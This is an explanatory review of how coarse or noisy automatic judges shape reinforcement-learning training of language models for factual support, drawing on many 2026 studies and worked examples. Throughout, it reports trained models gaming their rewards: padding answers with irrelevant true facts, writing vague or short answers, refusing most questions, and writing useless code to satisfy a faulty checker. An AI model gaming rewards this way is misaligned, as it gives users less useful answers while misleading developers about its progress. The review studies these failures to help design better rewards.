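Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, give the formula as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

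Four arguments with equal scores all have an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. If the scores are .9, .9, .9 and .8, the first three arguments get +.58 each and the last gets −1.73. Scores of .9, .9, .9 and .1 give the same advantages. The update is therefore equally strong whether the last argument is full of made-up claims or is as good as the others and scored slightly lower by chance.

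This rescaling helps when a judge's scores are close together but free of noise. Scores of .901, .902, .903 and .904 produce practically the same advantages as .1, .2, .3 and .4, which should remove most of the slowdown in Razin and colleagues' theorem. If the judge is noisy, the rescaling amplifies the noise. The most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' study gave an answer its most common score in at most about 80% of runs. If such a judge scores four equally good arguments, at least one score will differ from the usual one in about 59% of groups (1 − .8⁴). Nearly all of these groups will produce a full-strength update based only on chance.

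Ties can also do harm when the group contains a bad answer. Suppose the judge gives .9 to the clean health care argument, .9 to the one with two false sentences, .9 to a third argument and .1 to a very bad one. The argument with the false sentences gets an advantage of +.58, the same as the clean one, so the update makes the policy more likely to write the invented statistic again.

Gupta and Joshi describe two common modifications. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.8 produces an update eight times as strong as a gap of 0.1. This reduces the influence of small differences due to chance, but it also weakens the updates from small differences that are real. DAPO removes groups in which all the rewards are equal, since they provide no training signal, but this can't recover a difference that the judge missed.

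Finer scores produce fewer ties, but their benefit for training is less certain. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. The judges either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these scores to train small models with GRPO on groups of eight answers. Compared with true-or-false verdicts, the ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of groups with identical scores in seven.

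The models trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 23% of the time. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts when Zhang and colleagues checked both on fixed answers. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from .158 to .164 on a medical test. Checking all the criteria in one reply had the opposite effect. In all eight settings it produced more groups with no differences, and it led to better trained models in only six of 16 comparisons.

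### Why a judge can stop helping as the policy improves

A judge that works well early in training can become nearly useless later, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose again that each false sentence lowers the judge's score by .062 and that the judge's noise has a standard deviation of .15. If the number of false sentences in the policy's arguments has a standard deviation of four early in training, real differences account for 73% of the variance in the scores. If that standard deviation later falls to one, they account for only 15%. GRPO's advantages stay as large as before, so their size doesn't show that the policy is now learning mostly from noise.

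If the judge gives full marks to everything the policy writes, its scores provide no training signal. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the reward for a reasoning plan combined a quality score with whether the plan worked when executed. The paper proves that if a prompted judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score, execution success alone determines how the rewards rank the plans. A nearly constant score has almost the same effect. The paper therefore uses a reward model trained to distinguish good plans from altered ones for the same problem, since GRPO compares answers to the same problem.

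In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to alternate between answering questions and writing the criteria for scoring the answers. They tested it on 100 prompts, with a group of answers for each. From step 200 to step 800, all the answers in the group received the same reward for between 27% and 32% of the prompts. By step 1,000, the share was 44%. The model's average result on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

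Identical rewards may mean that the judge missed real differences or that the answers are equally good. Chen and colleagues' system is designed to separate the two cases by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. If the answers differ but their scores don't, the system attributes the identical scores to the criteria and uses the answers to train better criteria. If the answers are alike, it leaves them out of training.

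This can go wrong in two ways. Two arguments can use different evidence and be equally good, in which case the criteria have not failed. The system might also leave out the two health care arguments because they are nearly identical, even though one contains an invented statistic.

In mathematics, identical rewards are often a sign of success. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) reports that by step 80 of a training run, 443 more prompts were producing identical rewards. Over the same period, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems rose from 22% to 33%. When every answer to a problem is correct, the policy has little left to learn from it. But a coarse judge can give full marks to arguments that differ in quality, so full marks from it don't show that the policy has little left to learn.

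Developers can also change the prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts them to the current policy so that scores spread out again. This helps if the new prompts lead to larger differences between answers, but the judge still can't detect small differences on the old prompts.

### Choosing answers to use or imitate

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate answers from one or more teacher models, often after a judge has chosen the best ones.

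Best-of-n selection uses a judge's scores only to pick the top answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a judge that always ranks answers correctly is optimal for this, however small the gaps between its scores. Reinforcement learning with the same scores as rewards could still be very slow.

However, ties limit what selection can achieve. Suppose the judge gives full marks to 30% of a policy's arguments, including all the clean ones, which make up 10% of the total. The chance that at least one candidate gets full marks is 76% with four candidates and above 99% with 16. Adding more candidates then mostly adds ties, and the chosen argument is still clean only a third of the time. A judge that could identify the clean arguments would find one in 81% of groups of 16 and 99% of groups of 40.

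The developer's software still has to choose among the tied answers. It may take the first on the list, or apply a second rule such as preferring the longest. If it always takes the longest and a student model is trained to imitate the chosen answers, the student learns to write long answers whether or not they are better.

A coarse judge can still be useful when the candidates vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the judges' choices beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain on a 100-point scale was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Another language model graded the chosen answers, and one of the two judges was a smaller model from the grader's family, so some of the gain may reflect shared preferences.

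Mistakes in selection can do more harm in distillation than in preference training. In preference training, the 30 sentences shared by the clean and altered health care arguments largely cancel out, so the label mostly concerns the two sentences that differ. In distillation, the student learns to reproduce the whole chosen text, so if the judge chooses the altered argument, the student imitates the invented statistic just as it imitates the true sentences around it.

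### Random errors and blind spots

Random errors do less damage than one might expect from their number, because they push the policy in different directions and mostly cancel over many examples. Suppose a judge correctly labels 71% of pairs that differ by two false sentences, and its errors are random. With enough pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a strength ratio of .71 to .29, or about 2.5 to 1, in favour of the argument with fewer false sentences. This preference is in the right direction but weaker than perfect labels would produce.

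A similar calculation applies to rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi show that random errors multiply the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers by

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

where a false positive is a reward for a wrong answer and a false negative is a missing reward for a correct one. In claim-level checking, J equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. With rates of .80 and .05, J is .75, so the average signal is three-quarters as strong as with a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to predict the direction of training. With random errors, the policy should improve if J is positive, drift if it is zero and get worse if it is negative.

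In some experiments, models learned well despite many errors in their rewards or labels. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. With half the rewards reversed, J is zero and the model did not learn. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded preferences remained competitive when 25% of their labels were random. Their performance fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions, where the right choice tends to be clearer.

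Two studies that replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own mistakes seem to disagree about how many wrong labels training can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most results stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong labels, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as close. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average drop in the second study was only 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels, though it reached 9.8 points when all the labels were wrong. Tolerance also depends on the model and the task. In the first study, Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but got worse on graph problems at 50%.

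Blind spots are more dangerous than random errors. A judge has a blind spot if it makes the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. The policy can then learn to produce that feature, and more training examples reinforce that behavior rather than correct it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems with known answers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept wrong answers that were close to the right number, much as a coarse judge might accept an argument with only two false sentences. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all the rewards were equal, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with correct rewards.

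Egashira and colleagues next halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This reduced the checker's mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in that direction. Judges of evidence may have a similar one-sided tolerance. If a judge overlooks a missing "may" but marks down a cautious sentence as vague, training on its scores would push the policy towards overconfident claims.

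*MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini scoring its answers against lists of criteria. The rewards rose, but the answers met fewer of the criteria over time when stronger judges scored them. The training judges had been giving credit for information that was not in the answers.

Occasional accurate checks can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one training step in 10, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. In another test, the faulty checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the models learned to write useless code instead of solving the problem. Preventing that collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. Arguments on controversial topics have no perfect checker. The nearest equivalent would be careful human reading or a much stronger judge, and either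 would be expensive to use that often.

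## Results of training models for factual support with automatic judges

No method checks arguments perfectly, but researchers have trained models on automatic judges' verdicts, and some of these models make far fewer unsupported claims than before. Others learned to write very short answers or could score higher by padding their answers with true but irrelevant facts.

When this kind of training fails, the judge may have missed a difference, such as the one between a real statistic and an invented one. The reward may also measure the wrong thing, so that even a perfect judge would score a worse answer higher. Or the policy may learn a shortcut that raises its score without making it better at the task, such as writing two safe sentences instead of 32. These causes overlap, because a shortcut depends on a flaw in the judge or the reward, but the distinction matters because a judge that could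 detect smaller differences would not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

### Gains from imperfect judges

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long answers to factual questions. They decided against asking a judge for one factuality score, because even the best language models hallucinate and cannot reliably assess a long answer. Instead, Llama 3.3 70B splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. The reward is

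R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims and F is the number supported. W is 1 if a second judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

F / (T + 1) is close to the supported share, so it discourages false claims. A model could reach a high share by stating a few safe facts, so λ log(1 + F) rewards detail. W discourages answers that are accurate and detailed but off topic. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" said that he is an immigration lawyer and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

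The main version left out the detail term by setting λ = 0, and it used μ = .1. Across six benchmarks, the average share of claims that were supported rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time. The judge that supplied W was only the original 8-billion-parameter model.

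Nearly half of the gain in the supported share came before reinforcement learning, when the model imitated answers that the claim checker had rated most accurate. Nobody checked the results by hand, and the final evaluation used the same claim-checking method with different models, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of the method.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, obtained a similar gain with a much coarser reward. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against retrieved passages. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. For Qwen3-8B, this training cut the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the drop came almost entirely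 from incorrect claims. The model's average score on ten tests of other abilities stayed about the same (61.6 before, 62.2 after).

This reward gives a score of 0 both to an argument with two false sentences and to one with 20. A policy can still learn from it, probably because making fewer errors leads to more flawless answers, which get the reward. However, a policy that never wrote a flawless answer to a question would learn nothing from that question.

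Training can also work better when a language model judges the answers than when they must match a reference exactly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models to recall short facts and rewarded correct answers. Llama's accuracy on one question set rose only from 30.2% to 32.1% when answers had to match the expected wording exactly, but it rose to 46.4% when a language model judged whether the meaning was right. Judging short answers is easier than checking a long argument, but the judge did not have to be perfect to be much more useful than exact matching.

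Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tried to direct the signal at individual sentences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models with

R = answer score + average sentence score,

where the answer score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A language model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if it does neither. If a response has a positive advantage, the training method reverses the sign for contradicted sentences. If the advantage is negative, it reverses the sign for supported ones. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning.

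This method would fix only part of the problem in the health care example. Suppose the flawed argument gets an advantage of +.58. The sentence that reverses a finding contradicts its source, so its advantage becomes −.58. But none of the articles mentions the invented statistic, so a judge could label that sentence neutral, and its advantage would stay at +.58.

### Differences that the judge missed

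Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10. The share of unsupported claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, so a small difference in style or detail could easily have outweighed it.

This result is partly evidence that the judge has poor resolution for errors and partly evidence that the reward measured the wrong thing, since the prompt asked about general quality. A further test separates these explanations somewhat better. The researchers asked the judge from their yes-or-no method to rate factuality from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. This reward targeted the right property, but the judge's scores also depended on style.

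The choice of judge also mattered in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. In preliminary tests, training with Gemini-Flash as the judge gave worse results than training with GPT-OSS-120B, which checked answers against a document more strictly. The researchers give no figures for this comparison and did not study it systematically, so it is weak evidence of how much a better judge helps.

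### Avoiding errors by saying less

The main experiments in that December 2025 study show a policy finding a shortcut. The reward for a long answer was

R = A − .2 × format penalty − .2 × thinness penalty,

where A is 1 only if the judge finds every claim supported. The thinness penalty is 1 for an answer that says just enough, .5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one. GPT-OSS-120B supplied all three scores. The base models were Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model from Xiaomi.

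When the judge checked only Qwen3-4B's final answers, not its reasoning, the share of answers fully supported by a supplied document rose from 47.1% to 82.4%. The average number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.5. Multiplying these averages by the share of claims that were supported gives a drop from about 7.1 to 4.2 supported claims per answer, and from 1.4 to 0.3 unsupported ones. The answers therefore lost most of their unsupported claims, but also about 40% of their supported ones.

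An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even if the policy learns no new facts. If each claim is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims is flawless is

P = qⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported (q = .95), the chance that every claim is supported is 19% for an argument with 32 claims, 44% for one with 16 and 66% for one with eight. The thinness penalty is too small to remove this advantage for shorter arguments. A rich argument with 32 claims would get an average reward of .19, while a bare one with eight would get .66 − .20 = .46. A reward equal to the share of claims that are supported would average .95 at any length.

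A model can also raise its score by refusing to answer, because the researchers counted an answer with no claims as correct. On biographies written from memory, training raised the Qwen model's share of correct answers from 5% to 44%, but its trained versions refused about 30% of the questions. Most of this gain may therefore come from refusals rather than accurate biographies, though refusing is still better than inventing a biography.

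Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to make the answers more informative. One rewarded answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's, but this did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. They suspect the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the longer ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims directly, which made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

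Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the same shortcut when the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak. The trained model wrote short, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors. Tripling the penalty prevented this, so the all-or-nothing reward does not necessarily produce such answers.

### Paying for what an answer should cover

In August 2026, the Peking University and Xiaomi group behind the December study tried to specify what a good answer should contain. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models list required and optional points for each question. A prompted judge then labels each sentence of the answer as supported or unsupported and each point as covered or missing. The coverage score C is .8 times the share of required points covered. If the answer covers all the required points, optional points can add at most another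 .2.

The researchers combined three signals:

R = .5G + .4C + .1W,

where G is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported sentence, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. They compared this mixture with other rewards on Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported answers | Qwen: coverage | Llama: fully supported answers | Llama: coverage |
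|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | .459 | 20.6% | .364 |
| G only | 41.2% | .334 | 51.2% | .163 |
| G, detail and preference | 30.8% | .418 | 49.6% | .223 |
| G and C, equal weights | 25.8% | .480 | 49.9% | .457 |
| G, C and preference | 27.3% | .499 | 38.2% | .461 |
| C only | 9.7% | .546 | 14.9% | .528 |

Rewarding only G made the answers safer but less complete, and Llama's coverage fell by more than half. Rewarding only C did the opposite. Qwen's answers grew from 16 claims to 36, and fewer than one in ten were fully supported. These are mainly failures of the reward, because each policy improved on the property that the judge scored and got worse on the other.

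The mixtures improved both properties in both models. Under the three-part mixture, an argument with no false sentences that covers half the required points gets .66 before the preference bonus, while one that covers every point but contains two false sentences gets .40. False sentences therefore lower the reward a lot, but the policy still gets credit for the rest of the argument.

Wang and colleagues prefer the three-part mixture, although training Llama with it produced nearly the same coverage as equal weights on G and C and far fewer fully supported answers. The mixture did better on other tasks. For example, a judge preferred Llama's creative writing to a fixed competitor's 5.8% of the time after training with the three-part mixture, compared with 2.8% with equal weights. For Qwen, rewarding only G cut this rate from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the three-part mixture raised it to 29.2%.

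The averages don't show that training made the Qwen model worse at writing biographies from memory. About 10% of the original model's biographies were fully supported, compared with less than 1% after training with any of the five rewards. Wang and colleagues say that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, which explains low scores but not why they fell after training.

Rewarding coverage alone also failed in Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Eat Your Precision*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and rewarded it for the weighted share of listed points its answers covered. The answers became more complete but also longer, with more false and unnecessary content. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

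The researchers then added a precision score P, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. With C as the coverage score, the reward is

R = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C),

a weighted average that is low if either score is low. The weight β sets how much coverage counts relative to precision. To decide which sentences are necessary, the judge gives each listed point one credit and divides it equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences repeat the same point, each gets a third, which may be below the judge's cut-off.

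With this reward, coverage was about the same as when it was the only reward, and GPT-5.4 preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge in both cases, so the reward formula caused the earlier failure. The judge's verdicts on which sentences were necessary agreed only moderately with those of stronger models.

Ryu and colleagues cite similar evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who found that the problem remained with a stronger checker. Judges that used the lists could still prefer trained answers that judges without the lists rated worse overall.

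### Which gains survived a fair comparison

These studies used different models, tests and judges, so their gains are hard to compare. In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated five published methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which they call FactGRPO. They first followed each method's own set-up as closely as they could:

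| Method | Published gain, in points | Gain in the rerun, in points |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biographies | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FactAlign, retrained | 24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model, short questions | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| FactGRPO, biographies | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| FAITH, short questions | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The gains are measured differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. FLAME's factual gain partly held up, but its claim to keep answers equally helpful did not. FactAlign's released model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points. The retrained version was trained without some of the general data, which may explain its loss.

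KnowRL's gain holds only for an accuracy score that leaves out refused questions. The released model refused 93% of questions, compared with 10% for its starting model, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500.

KnowRL's reward shows why refusing can pay. Part of it gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns on average

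2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is less than 1 whenever p is below two-thirds. A perfect judge would create the same incentive. In four of the reruns, the policy came to refuse nearly every question. A run with the paper's learning rate and an initial round of supervised training avoided this, so the incentive does not always win.

The FactGRPO rerun provides little evidence about the full method because Amatya and colleagues used only 11% of the published training steps and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. With this reduced training, they achieved about 5% of the published gain on biographies.

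They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave the resulting models the same four tests. None did significantly better than the original model, except in two cases on biographies after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's combined score for accuracy and completeness rose by .017. FAITH had a higher share of supported claims, but only because its answers were about one word long. On a test of common misconceptions, FactGRPO's and FAITH's scores fell by 18 and 25 percentage points, respectively.

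The comparison is a good reason to distrust the size of published gains, but it is weaker evidence that the methods cannot work, because the researchers trained each model only once and with smaller budgets than the original papers used. The results also depended on the choice of evidence. When the researchers checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, the supported share fell by about 20 points for most methods, and FactGRPO became significantly better than the untrained model. The comparison did not include the all-or-nothing rewards or the mixtures with coverage.

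### True but irrelevant claims

A reward that counts supported claims can favour facts that do not answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found this when they changed the terms in their reward:

| Reward terms | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o prefers it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
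| Share and detail (λ = .01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = .01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = .1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only the supported share increased the number of supported claims, although the researchers had warned that this reward leads to less detailed answers. The answers became less relevant instead. When the reward included the detail term but no preference term, the model had the highest supported share in the table, but its answers did worst in GPT-4o's judgments.

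The health care example shows how the formula rewards such padding. Suppose an argument makes 32 claims and two are false. With λ = 0, the factual part of its reward is 30 / 33 = .909. If the policy removes both false claims, this rises to 30 / 31 = .968. If it keeps them and adds 20 true facts about the history of hospitals, the reward rises to 50 / 53 = .943. Adding irrelevant facts therefore raises the reward by more than half as much as removing both errors. With λ = .1, the detail term adds another .050 for the irrelevant facts and nothing for removing the errors, so padding raises the reward more than correcting the argument does.

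The preference term, worth .1, can outweigh this gain if padding makes the answer lose to the original model's. But the term is too small to outweigh the gain when the model knows little about the subject. An answer with five supported claims out of 20 gets 5 / 21 = .238, and adding 20 irrelevant facts raises this to 25 / 41 = .610. In one of Amatya and colleagues' examples, the model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, so it described what garden designers do in general, and the factual part of its reward was .93.

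These calculations all assume that the judge counts every claim correctly, so the problem is what the reward measures. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, even when it included the preference term.

They describe this as the model exploiting its reward, but their short training run is weak evidence that it learned to. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, at the low end of the 36–46% range for methods that gave long answers. The table above is better evidence of exploitation, because the answers in it became less popular as the reward put more weight on supported claims.

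Even these percentages may be too high. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 99% of the automatic "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. They confirmed 97% of the factual-support judge's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so it was also too strict.

An all-or-nothing reward has the opposite weakness. It gives the policy no reason to pad, because an extra fact can't make a flawed answer flawless and might add another error. Chen, Asai and colleagues' results fit this. Rewarding the share of facts that were supported lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a general helpfulness test from 54.7 to 42.2, and its answers tended to be vague and superficial. With the all-or-nothing reward, it scored 53.9.

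### Tests of finer and coarser rewards

No published experiment on factual support seems to have varied only the judge's resolution. Several studies varied the number of values the reward could take, but a finer scale does not by itself help a judge detect an invented statistic.

The December 2025 study by Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of how many values the reward can take. They trained one model to maximise the share of supported claims and another on an all-or-nothing version of that reward, using the same judge and method of checking. The finer reward gave slightly better accuracy on individual claims but little advantage on whole answers. The two rewards also differed in another way, because the all-or-nothing version favours short answers.

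Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with 0–10 ratings. Training with the ratings gave better results, but the ratings were also more repeatable in seven of eight settings. The better results could have come from the higher repeatability instead of the finer scale.

Other results favour coarse rewards or show no difference. In *CoRPO* (2025), changing a judge's ratings from a 10-point to a four-point scale raised the trained model's average score over 16 attempts from .37 to .56 on familiar tasks. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) reduced verdicts from three levels to two because judges agreed less about "partially satisfied" than about the other levels. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a study of screen control, rewards with two, four, six and eight levels gave average results between 64.8 and 65.2.

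Egashira and colleagues lowered a checker's resolution directly by making it accept wrong answers close to the right number, and training stalled. But their problems were in arithmetic. A similar test for groundedness could start with arguments whose false sentences are known. One judge would detect every false sentence, while another would treat arguments with up to two false sentences as clean. Researchers would give both judges the same scale, rate of random errors and reward variance. If resolution limits what a policy can learn, the policy trained with the tolerant judge should stop improving at about two false sentences per argument, while the other continues towards zero.
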